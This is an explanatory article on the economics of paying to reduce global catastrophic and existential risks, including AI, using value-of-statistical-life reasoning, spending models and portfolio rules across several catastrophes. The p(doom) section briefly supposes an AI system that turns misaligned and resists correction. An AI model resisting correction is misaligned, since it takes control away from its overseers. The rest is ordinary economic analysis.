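# How much society should spend to reduce catastrophic and existential risks, from AI and other sources

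## Putting a price on a small chance of mass death

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large part of humanity or destroys much of world income. Nuclear war and pandemics from engineered pathogens are the usual examples, and many researchers add disasters caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these events also carry existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Mitigation is anything that makes a catastrophe less likely. Governments can fund measures such as vaccine research and arms inspections, or they can slow a dangerous technology, in which case society gives up some output. Economists who study catastrophic risk try to work out how much of its income a society should give up for mitigation.

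The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) includes the question of how much, if anything, society should pay to make global catastrophes less likely. Another economics research agenda, Forethought's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risk*, includes the question of how to divide funds among correlated extinction risks. Answers to these questions start from a tool that governments already use for road safety and clean air.

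### Willingness to pay and the value of a statistical life

Willingness to pay is the most a person or society would give up, in money or as a share of consumption, to remove or reduce a risk. A cyclist who would buy a helmet at $50 but not at $51 has a willingness to pay of $50 for the protection it gives.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) converts what people would pay for a small reduction in risk into an amount per death prevented. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and that each would pay $1,000 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so their VSL is $10 million. This figure describes how people trade money for small changes in risk, and does not put a price on any particular person.

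Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, give the formal version. Let *w* be a person's wealth, *p* the probability of death, *u(w)* the person's utility if alive and *v(w)* the utility if dead, which need not be zero because people care about what they leave to their children. Expected utility is (1 − *p*)*u(w)* + *p* *v(w)*. Holding that constant while *p* and *w* change gives

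VSL = [*u(w)* − *v(w)*] / [(1 − *p*)*u′(w)* + *p* *v′(w)*]

The numerator is the welfare that a person loses by dying. The denominator is expected marginal utility, which converts welfare into dollars. Marginal utility is the extra welfare from one more unit of consumption, and it is higher when people consume less. For example, $100 means more to someone living on $10,000 a year than to someone living on $100,000. Risk aversion (η) measures how fast marginal utility rises as consumption falls. In the most common formula, marginal utility equals consumption to the power −η, so with η = 2, a person whose consumption halves values the next dollar four times as much. Estimates of η in finance and macroeconomics range from 2 to 5.

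Economists estimate the VSL by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing the choices they make. US agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs, while European agencies rely mainly on surveys. Martin and Pindyck put the range of estimates at 3 to 10 times lifetime income or consumption, with an average of about 7. One analysis of American soldiers' decisions to re-enlist for a bonus implied a lower figure of $3 million to $4 million. Wage data may understate the extra pay most people would want for taking a risk, because dangerous jobs may attract people who mind danger less.

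The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. US agencies do not always use such figures. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on health benefits when it sets air pollution limits.

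The discount rate is the yearly rate at which an analyst lowers the weight of later welfare or, in government practice, of later dollars. A $100 benefit ten years from now counts as $51 today at a rate of 7%, and as $82 at 2%. The White House budget office lowered its rates from 3% and 7% in its 2003 guidance to 2% in its 2023 guidance, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. It rescinded the 2023 guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

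The last concept is the public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so each party is tempted to let others pay. If one country funds a laboratory network that stops a pandemic early, its neighbours are safer too, even if they contributed nothing. The Global Priorities Institute classes catastrophe mitigation as a public good both between countries and between generations, and expects markets and governments to supply too little of it.

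### One per cent of ten million dollars

The simplest estimate takes one multiplication. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes a VSL of $10 million and a 1% risk of death:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

US GDP per person was $90,012 in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product per capita*. An average American would therefore give up more than a year's output to eliminate a 1% risk of death. At a value of $14.2 million per statistical life, which the transportation department uses, that American would give up $142,000, or about 19 months of output.

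The comparison sets the value of a person's whole remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more, against a single year of GDP. Spread over 40 years, $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life, nearly three times GDP per head, which is why avoiding such a small probability of death can be worth more than a year's income. The spending can also be spread over time. If the danger lies somewhere in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that the same willingness to pay supports spending 5–10% of income annually. Even that is an upper limit, because it assumes the spending removes the risk completely. How much a society should actually spend depends on how far the spending lowers the probability of the catastrophe.

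Richard Posner in 2004 and Jason Matheny in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) had already reasoned this way, using the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid extinction.

### A cost-benefit test for the United States

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley evaluate a specific programme using the test that US agencies apply to safety rules. They count only American lives and do not base their case on the value of future generations.

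They base their estimate of the danger on the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If every decade carries the same risk *x*, then 1 − (1 − *x*)¹⁰ = 17%, so *x* is about 1.85%.

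Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each person's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5/9. Multiplying that by the 1.85% chance of a catastrophe gives 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which lowers the figure to about 1% over the decade. That is roughly ten times an American's chance of dying in a road accident.

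Several of these steps are open to dispute. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1%; the 5% is for full-scale war, and whether such a war would kill 5 billion people depends mostly on how much smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and ruin harvests. Some scientists doubt that the effect would be so severe, and Shulman himself expects fewer deaths than the 5.5 billion estimate the chapter cites. Leaving out nuclear war, however, only lowers the total to about 13% a century and the personal risk to about 0.75% a decade. The AI figure matters more. It is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives, and an existential catastrophe could in principle leave most people alive but permanently without power. Spreading the risk evenly across decades is also a simplification. Shulman and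 Thornley concede that the greatest AI and pandemic risk may be more than ten years away, though they also expect advanced AI sooner than Ord's figure implies, which would bring the risk forward.

Most of the programme deals with disease. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory that would search waterways and wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. The nuclear proposals include taking land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. The government would also fund research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, on how those systems work internally, and on rules for developing them.

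The itemised costs total $319.6 billion over ten years, which Shulman and Thornley describe as "less than $400 billion". About 94% of this would be spent on biological risks. At most $10 billion would be spent on AI, although they estimate that it is the largest of the three dangers.

They then assume that the whole package lowers the probability of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

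1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points (5/9 of 0.1, rounded down).
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the transportation department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a 7% discount rate reduces it to $646 billion.

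The programme's benefits exceed its $400 billion cost. About 80% of the life-years it would save belong to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone is worth about $517 billion.

### How small the risk reduction can be

Those four steps do not use the 17%, the 1.85% or the 1%, which serve only to make a reduction of 0.1 points believable. That reduction is the least supported part of the argument. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a great many ways our world might turn out, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the assumption more vividly but adds no evidence for it, and they acknowledge that a full defence would need more space than they have.

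The benefit is proportional to the reduction in risk, so the programme breaks even if the reduction is 400/646 of the assumed one, or about 0.062 points. The reduction could therefore be 38% smaller than assumed before the cost exceeded the benefit. The table shows the same calculation under other assumptions, with the cost kept at $400 billion.

| Assumptions | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Smallest cut that covers the cost |
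|---|---|---|
| VSL $7 million, discount rate 7% | $646 billion | 0.062 points (1 in 1,600) |
| Same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 0.077 points (1 in 1,300) |
| VSL $14.2 million, 7% | $1.3 trillion | 0.031 points (1 in 3,300) |
| VSL $11.8 million, 3% | $1.6 trillion | 0.025 points (1 in 4,000) |
| $100,000 per year of healthy life, 7% | $412 billion | 0.097 points (1 in 1,030) |
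| VSL $4 million, 7% | $369 billion | 0.108 points (1 in 920) |

The next-to-last row uses a measure common in medicine, the cost per year of healthy life gained. The programme barely passes on that measure, and the package as a whole would fail at $50,000 a year, a threshold American researchers also cite. It fails at the VSL implied by soldiers' re-enlistment too. The break-even VSL is about $4.3 million, well below any figure the transportation department uses.

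Whether the programme is worth its cost also depends on the size of the underlying risk. To justify $400 billion, it would have to cut the risk by 0.062 percentage points, which is about a thirtieth of a ten-year risk of 1.85% and seems a modest requirement. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove a third of it. If the chance of a global catastrophe were below about 0.6% a century, the programme could not break even if it eliminated the risk entirely. A sceptic therefore has to believe either that the risk is far smaller than Ord's figures or that the measures would do almost nothing to reduce it.

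Shulman and Thornley think the true reduction in risk is nearer 0.5 percentage points. Benefits would then be more than five times costs, or more than twenty times with a value of a statistical life of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate. That estimate is bold, because it would mean removing over a quarter of the decade's total risk with a package that spends little on AI and nuclear weapons.

One of their footnotes contains a more modest argument that is more persuasive. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1%, and lowering it by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year. The programme's pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year. Most of the programme's spending can therefore be justified by a kind of disaster that has already happened, without forecasting an unprecedented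 one, although the one-fifth reduction is again a judgement.

### Where the value of a statistical life stops working

The VSL is calculated from people's choices about small risks, and scaling those choices up to a whole life gives a sum that almost nobody could pay. Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2018), in *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic and at Gunpoint*, fitted a single model to American data on consumption, investment, health spending and insurance. They estimated a VSL of about $8.4 million. Their "gunpoint" value, the amount the average person would pay to escape certain, immediate death, was $447,000. The published version (Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour, 2022) lowered these estimates to $4.98 million and $251,000, but the VSL was still nearly twenty times the gunpoint value.

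The gap arises because willingness to pay does not rise in proportion to the risk. Someone who has paid to remove some risk has less money left, so each remaining dollar matters more and they will pay less to remove the next equal amount. They also cannot pay more in total than they own and can expect to earn. The VSL scales up the price of a small reduction in risk as if people would pay at the same rate to avoid certain death.

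A high risk of death can also raise what people will pay, because someone who will probably die anyway has little reason to save money and might spend almost all of it on a slightly better chance of survival. Martin and Pindyck allow that, for this kind of reason, people might pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death. The estimates by Hugonnier and colleagues suggest that the shortage of money has the larger effect when risks are large.

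Adding up the VSL across a whole nation creates a similar problem. Martin and Pindyck point out that the total can easily exceed the present value of everything the country will produce over the next 40 years. At $14.2 million per person, the total for the United States is about 158 years of GDP at the 2025 level. No country could pay that, so we cannot use the VSL to price an extinction that is certain to happen.

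The reply is that the VSL is being used only to value small changes in risk. A catastrophe may kill billions, but the chance that it kills any given person in any given year is low, and mitigation changes that chance only slightly. Hugonnier and colleagues themselves conclude that the VSL is the right measure for policies that slightly change the risk of death across a large population. Martin and Pindyck defend its use for pandemics on the same ground. The programme that Shulman and Thornley propose would lower each American's risk by about 1 in 18,000 a year, a smaller change than the 1 in 10,000 that VSL studies often use. It would cost about $1,200 a person over ten years, too little to make anyone value their remaining dollars much more.

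The reply is weaker for the $100,000 sum, because a 1% risk is a hundred times the usual increment and the payment is larger than a year's output per head. The 2018 estimates by Hugonnier and colleagues imply a straight-line price of about $84,000 for avoiding a 1% risk, nearly a fifth of what the same person would pay to escape certain death. Real willingness to pay must be lower than $84,000, though spreading the cost over many years narrows the difference. Jones's full model deals with the problem directly by letting marginal utility rise as spending reduces consumption.

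## How much to spend on one extinction risk: the case of AI

In the 2025 model of Jones, a representative person has an income *y* and splits it between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*. At the end of the period, which lasts ten years in the baseline, AI either causes human extinction or does not. The probability of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as spending rises. A survivor has a future worth *V* in welfare, and β discounts that future to the present. The person cares only about their own life and chooses *x* to maximise

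*u*(*y* − *x*) + [1 − δ(*x*)] β*V*

### The rule for the best level of spending

At the best level, the last dollar spent costs as much welfare as it saves:

*u′*(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) β*V*

The left side is the welfare lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk which that dollar buys, times the value of the life at stake. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *c* *u′*(*c*) turns this into a rule for *s*, the share of income that goes to mitigation:

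*s*/(1 − *s*) = *E* × δ(*x*) × β*V*/[*u′*(*c*) *c*]

*E* is the elasticity of risk with respect to spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last factor is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so a VSL of $10 million is roughly 180 years of consumption. Jones assumes a 1% risk and an elasticity of 0.01, which he considers a cautious guess, and gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

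The elasticity and the remaining risk both change as spending rises, so a full solution needs a formula for the risk. Jones uses

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ exp(−α*Nx*)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no mitigation, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. *N* people each spend *x*, and α measures how effective their spending is. Jones calculates α from a more intuitive number, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. For a period of *T* years, α*N* = −*T* ln(1 − ξ).

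### The baseline

In the baseline, the risk is 1%, the danger arrives in ten years, and spending can remove at most half of the risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Risk aversion η is 2, and the yearly discount factor is 0.99.

These values give α*N* = 10 × ln 2 = 6.93. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live has only 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones scales the value of life down from 180 to 135. The condition for the best spending becomes

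exp(6.93*s*) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 0.99¹⁰ × 135 × (1 − *s*)² = 4.23(1 − *s*)²

The left side rises with *s* because each additional dollar removes less risk. The right side falls because marginal utility rises as consumption shrinks. The two sides are equal at *s* = 15.8% of GDP. Spending that much every year for ten years removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a risk of 0.67%.

Optimal spending drops to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is half the baseline or if the value of a statistical life is $5 million. It drops to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. More effective spending can also lower the optimum. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the optimum falls to 12.5%, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk. Modest concern for future people, counting one later generation as large as the present one, raises the optimum to 29.5%.

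Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges. The risk varied from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs, zero in 33.1%, and positive but below 1% in the remaining 1.8%.

Spending can be zero because even the first dollar has a limited effect. If that dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, so does every later one, because later dollars remove less risk and reduce welfare more. In the baseline condition, the right side at *s* = 0 is 4.23 for a risk of 1%, and it shrinks in proportion to the risk. It is below 1, so spending is zero, when the risk is under about 0.24%. Jones does not state that threshold, which comes from dividing 1% by 4.23. By the same calculation,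 spending is also zero if less than about 12% of the risk is removable.

### Counting the cost for all ten years

The baseline answer spends more on reducing the risk than the reduction is worth. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Future life is worth about 122 years of consumption after discounting, so that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of income. Jones values removing the entire 1% risk at 1.2 years of GDP, which is less than the baseline spends to remove a third of it.

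The cause is a mismatch of units. The figure of 135 measures life in single years of consumption, while the income that the person divides up covers ten years. In ten-year units, remaining life is worth 13.5, and the condition becomes

exp(6.93*s*) = 0.423(1 − *s*)²

The right side is below 1 even at *s* = 0, so the best spending in the baseline is zero. The first dollar of mitigation would buy about 42 cents' worth of safety. The table shows the solutions to both versions of the equation for different risks, with the other baseline values unchanged.

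| Risk over ten years | Optimal share of GDP per year, Jones's equation | Same, with the cost counted for all ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 3% | 27.4% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

The correction raises the threshold for any spending from 0.24% to about 2.4%. By a rough recalculation, about five in six simulations would then give zero, instead of one in three. Including the later generation brings the corrected baseline back up to about 4.9% of GDP. The quick estimate of 1.8% is also a share of one year's income, equivalent to 0.18% a year over a decade, or some $55 billion a year for the United States.

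In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the version published as a book chapter, Jones (2025) keeps his main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. The abstract extends the period of danger from the next decade to the next "decade or two". Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not name the right amount but that it was far above present spending. That view can still hold after the correction, but only if the risk is higher or spending is more effective than in the baseline.

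### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their economic activity. If a country gave up that much in response to a 0.3% risk, he argues, spending a similar share of GDP to reduce the risk from AI could be reasonable.

The comparison shows that people accept large losses to avoid death, but not how much they should accept. Jones grants that there is little reason to think 4% was the optimal amount, and that the pandemic was short. Duration matters because losing 4% of GDP to avoid a 0.3% risk is proportional to losing about 13% of one year's GDP to avoid a 1% risk, but only 1.3% a year if the loss is spread over a decade. People also knew that the virus was killing them and that staying at home reduced their exposure, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge about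 AI.

An earlier model by Jones and two colleagues gives a higher figure for Covid. Using an early mortality estimate of 0.44%, they found that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. But that figure is for removing the whole risk, and lockdowns removed only part of it.

### How large the risk is

Jones's 1% is lower than most AI researchers' estimates. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

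Newer estimates have not narrowed the range. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question and got a mean of 10.2%, with far less disagreement than among the researchers. The agreement is weak evidence, since the models learned from much the same human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a mean of 50.5% among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. The estimates clearly depend on who answers. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans noted that at the conference where Jones presented his paper, those who gave superintelligent AI a good chance of killing everyone came disproportionately from Silicon Valley.

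Forecasters tend to give lower numbers. In March 2026, users of the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Metaculus users have little reason to predict extinction, because they would not be alive to receive points for a correct forecast. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier attempt to get 22 people on opposite sides to work through their disagreement. The concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%.

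In Jones's formula, δ₀ is the risk over one period if nobody spends anything on mitigation, and none of these numbers measures exactly that. The researchers' question had no deadline, and people who answer such questions presumably expect some safety work to happen. Spread evenly to 2100, the Metaculus figure comes to about 0.4% a decade. That is enough to justify spending under Jones's equation but far too little once the cost covers all ten years. The concerned experts' 20% comes to about 3% a decade, which is enough to justify spending in both cases. Spreading the risk evenly understates the near-term danger if powerful AI arrives soon.

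Estimates also depend on how people break the question down. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, multiply the probabilities that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work, that it takes over the main decisions, and that its goals conflict with human welfare. They add the chance that an initially well-aligned system later goes wrong and resists correction. Setting all four probabilities at 50% gives a 19% risk of catastrophe. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects to the assumption, in work like Jones's, that a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. A lower chance of harm would reduce δ₀ in proportion.

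### What safety money buys

The effectiveness of spending is the less well supported of the two inputs, because not even a survey has estimated it. Jones tries almost every value of φ and ξ between 0 and 1 but has no data to favour one over another. Shulman and Thornley expect their $400 billion programme to cut risk by 0.1 percentage points. Jones's baseline is more pessimistic. Under his formula, the same money, about 1.3% of a year's US GDP, lowers extinction risk by about 0.0045 points, less than a twentieth as much. The two estimates concern different risks, but no measurement supports either one.

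The best amount to spend also depends on the shape of the formula. With an exponential curve, the first dollar is only slightly more productive than the second, so spending nothing can be best. In practice, though, researchers may begin with cheap precautions that do a lot of good. If the elasticity were 0.01 at every level of spending, as in Jones's quick estimate, some spending would always be worthwhile.

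In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. At $10 million for each of 330 million American lives, ten years of that spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points, or 1 in 3,300. Under his baseline formula, that trillion dollars lowers the risk by only about 0.011 points. The spending is therefore easy to justify only if safety work is about three times as productive as in the baseline, which is quite possible for the first trillion.

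In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that initially devotes 50% of its computing power to developing stronger models, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Over 18 months of rapid progress, safety research builds knowledge that lowers all later danger. If the company gives up about two months' worth of customer services and moves that computing power to safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a milder scenario. The reduction is largest when the extra safety research comes early.

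These returns are much better than Jones assumes, but they follow from assumptions about how safety research reduces danger. Gan describes the results as a scenario built from risk judgments. They are useful for comparing ways to fund safety research, but they cannot confirm that the research works.

### What risk faster growth is worth

Jones's spending model takes it as given that companies will develop AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks whether society should use the technology at all. Successful AI raises growth in consumption from 2% to 10% a year, but there is a one-time probability δ that it kills everyone. Society should accept the gamble if

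(1 − δ) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on risk aversion (η). It is 35% when η is close to 1, 4.9% when η = 2, and 1.9% when η = 3. When η is above 1, welfare has a ceiling however much people consume, so people who are already well off gain little from becoming enormously richer. At η = 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%.

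If AI also halves ordinary mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk at η = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. This is because a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets the chance of dying from AI, and the value of living longer does not shrink as people get richer.

Risk aversion (η) matters much less for the spending decision than for the gamble. With the value of life held fixed, Jones's baseline equation gives spending of 18.0%, 15.8% and 14.2% of GDP for η = 1, 2 and 3. In that equation η only affects how painful it is to give up some consumption, whereas in the gamble it determines how much the extra growth is worth.

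Growiec and Prettner find a far lower tolerance for risk. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, η is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. Under these assumptions, a planner acting for humanity would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would accept AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after AI took control.

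Much of the gap comes from the value they place on being alive. In Jones's model, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, based on the value of a statistical life. With η = 2, life stops being worth living when consumption falls to a seventh of today's level. Growiec and Prettner set that point at bare subsistence, but their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times as high, which would put subsistence at roughly a dollar a year for an average American. At η = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, around seventy times Jones's figure. Keeping their growth and discount rates but using Jones's value of life raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

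The planner would therefore give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This figure assumes η = 1, and using Jones's value of life would lower it only to about 80%, because most of the result comes from growth. In an economy growing at 30% a year, people whose consumption falls to an eighth would be back at the old level in seven years. The calculation also assumes that the payment removes the risk completely. It therefore gives little guidance on what a country growing at 2% should spend on safety research that may not work.

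## Choosing among several catastrophes at once

Jones's model treats AI as the only danger that society can pay to reduce, but measures against pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change draw on the same income. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society can spend too much if it applies the ordinary cost-benefit test to each danger separately and pays for every measure whose benefit exceeds its cost, because large measures change one another's value.

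### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

In their simplest example, consumption is 1 today and would be 1 at a future date, but two catastrophes are certain to strike then. Each one halves consumption, so a society that does nothing will have 0.25 left. Averting either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption at both dates. With η = 2 and no discounting, welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption.

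| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society does best by averting exactly one of the two catastrophes, even though averting either one passes the ordinary cost-benefit test. While both threaten, society would pay up to 40% of consumption to avert either one, and doing so costs 35%. But it would pay only 60% to avert both, less than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate amounts.

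The 40% figure depends on the other catastrophe, which economists call a background risk. Because people will be poorer after losing half their consumption to it, each unit they save is worth more to them. Once society has averted one catastrophe, this effect disappears, and society would pay only a third of its remaining consumption to avert the other. That is less than the 35% cost, so society should avert only one. The same is true for any cost between 33% and 40%.

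### Benefits add and costs multiply

In the full model, catastrophes strike at random. Each type has a constant average frequency, can strike repeatedly, and permanently lowers consumption by a random percentage each time. Let *w* be willingness to pay to eliminate one type, as a permanent share of consumption, and let τ be the share that eliminating it actually costs. Martin and Pindyck convert both into units of welfare:

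*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − η) − 1

*K* = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

For η above 1, society should avert the set of catastrophes with the highest score:

Score = (1 + sum of *B*) / product of (1 + *K*)

Averting nothing gives a score of 1. Benefits add because each type of catastrophe is a separate term in the welfare formula, and eliminating that type removes its term. Costs multiply because each tax takes a share of what is left after the others. The rule does not reproduce the numbers in the two-period example, where both catastrophes are certain to strike on the same date.

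Suppose a society is already going to avert a catastrophe with benefit *B*₁. It should avert another only if

*B*₂/*K*₂ > 1 + *B*₁

The ordinary test requires only that this ratio exceed 1. In one example with η = 3, society would pay up to 60% of consumption to avert one catastrophe and up to 20% to avert a smaller one, and averting the smaller one costs 10%. *B*₁ is 5.25, so the hurdle is 6.25, but the ratio for the smaller catastrophe is only 2.4. Averting it as well would raise total willingness to pay from 60% to 61.7%. The increase is about 4% of the consumption left after paying the 60%, well below the 10% cost.

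Small catastrophes create the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces many identical ones, and averting each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. At η = 2, society should avert only 17, at a total cost of about 23% of consumption. At η = 4, it should avert six.

Most real measures reduce the risk of a catastrophe without eliminating it. The rule also applies to these measures, because *B* is proportional to the share of the risk they remove. If society would pay 50% of consumption to eliminate a risk at η = 2, then *B* is 1. Halving the risk gives a *B* of 0.5, and society would pay 33% of consumption for that, two-thirds as much as for eliminating it.

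### Why the best single choice can be a mistake

Choosing the most valuable measure first and working down the list does not always produce the best set. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes and η = 2. Averting catastrophe X costs a third of consumption, and society would pay up to half. Averting Y or Z costs 20% each, and society would pay up to 37.5% for each. In welfare units, X has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while Y and Z each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25.

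| Set averted | Share of consumption spent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Y alone, or Z alone | 20% | 1.6/1.25 = 1.28 |
| X alone | 33% | 2/1.5 = 1.33 |
| Y and Z | 36% | 2.2/1.56 = 1.41 |
| X with either Y or Z | 47% | 2.6/1.88 = 1.39 |
| All three | 57% | 3.2/2.34 = 1.37 |

A society that could avert only one catastrophe should choose X, but the best set is Y and Z without X. Averting Y and Z costs only slightly more than averting X and brings a fifth more benefit. A society that started with X would add Y or Z and then stop at a score of 1.39, because averting the remaining one as well would lower the score. At η = 2 the scores convert directly to consumption, so stopping there instead of choosing Y and Z is equivalent to losing about 1.5% of consumption forever. The only sure way to find the best set is to compare every possible set, which means 128 sets for seven catastrophes.

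### When the ordinary test still works

The ordinary test is still a safe way to reject measures, because in this model a measure that costs more than society would pay for it on its own never belongs in the best set.

The test also works when the chosen measures are small in total, because they then barely change marginal utility. Shulman and Thornley's programme is small in this sense, since it would cost about 0.13% of US GDP a year for ten years and its benefits are worth about 2% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP on AI risk alone, as in Jones's baseline, would not be small.

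With logarithmic utility (η = 1), the test works at any scale, because giving up 10% of remaining consumption reduces welfare by the same amount however much people have already given up. Most estimates of η are above 1, though.

The problem also disappears if catastrophes and the measures against them both lower the growth rate of consumption instead of its level. Martin and Pindyck accept this but find it less reasonable to treat costs as lost growth. They are probably right about vaccine factories and port inspections, which need money every year. But much of the cost of slowing AI development would be lost growth.

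### An illustration with seven catastrophes

To illustrate the rule, Martin and Pindyck apply it to seven catastrophes, assuming that growth and the discount rate are both 2% a year. The last two columns show the willingness to pay to avert each catastrophe and whether the best set includes it.

| Catastrophe | Expected events per century | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | η = 2 | η = 4 |
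|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major pandemic | 2 | 17% | 2% | 15.9%, avert | 30.9%, avert |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, accept | 18.0%, avert |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 5.6% | 3% | 8.6%, avert | 14.1%, avert |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, avert | 7.9%, accept |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, avert | 9.6%, avert |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, avert | 8.2%, accept |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1%, accept | 2.0%, accept |

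All seven catastrophes pass the ordinary test at both values of η, but the best set to avert leaves out two at η = 2 and three at η = 4. A higher η means more risk aversion, which gives the worst outcomes much more weight. This favours action on climate, because a climate catastrophe is rare but severe. Bioterrorism is more frequent but much milder, so willingness to pay to avert it rises far less with η.

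Following the ordinary test here would be a much smaller mistake than doing nothing. By the scoring rule, averting all seven catastrophes instead of the best set is equivalent to losing about 0.9% of consumption at η = 2 and 1.9% at η = 4, while averting the best set is worth a permanent rise in consumption of 28% and 51% respectively. Some of the choices are also very close. At η = 4, storms would join the best set if averting them cost 1.96% of consumption instead of 2%.

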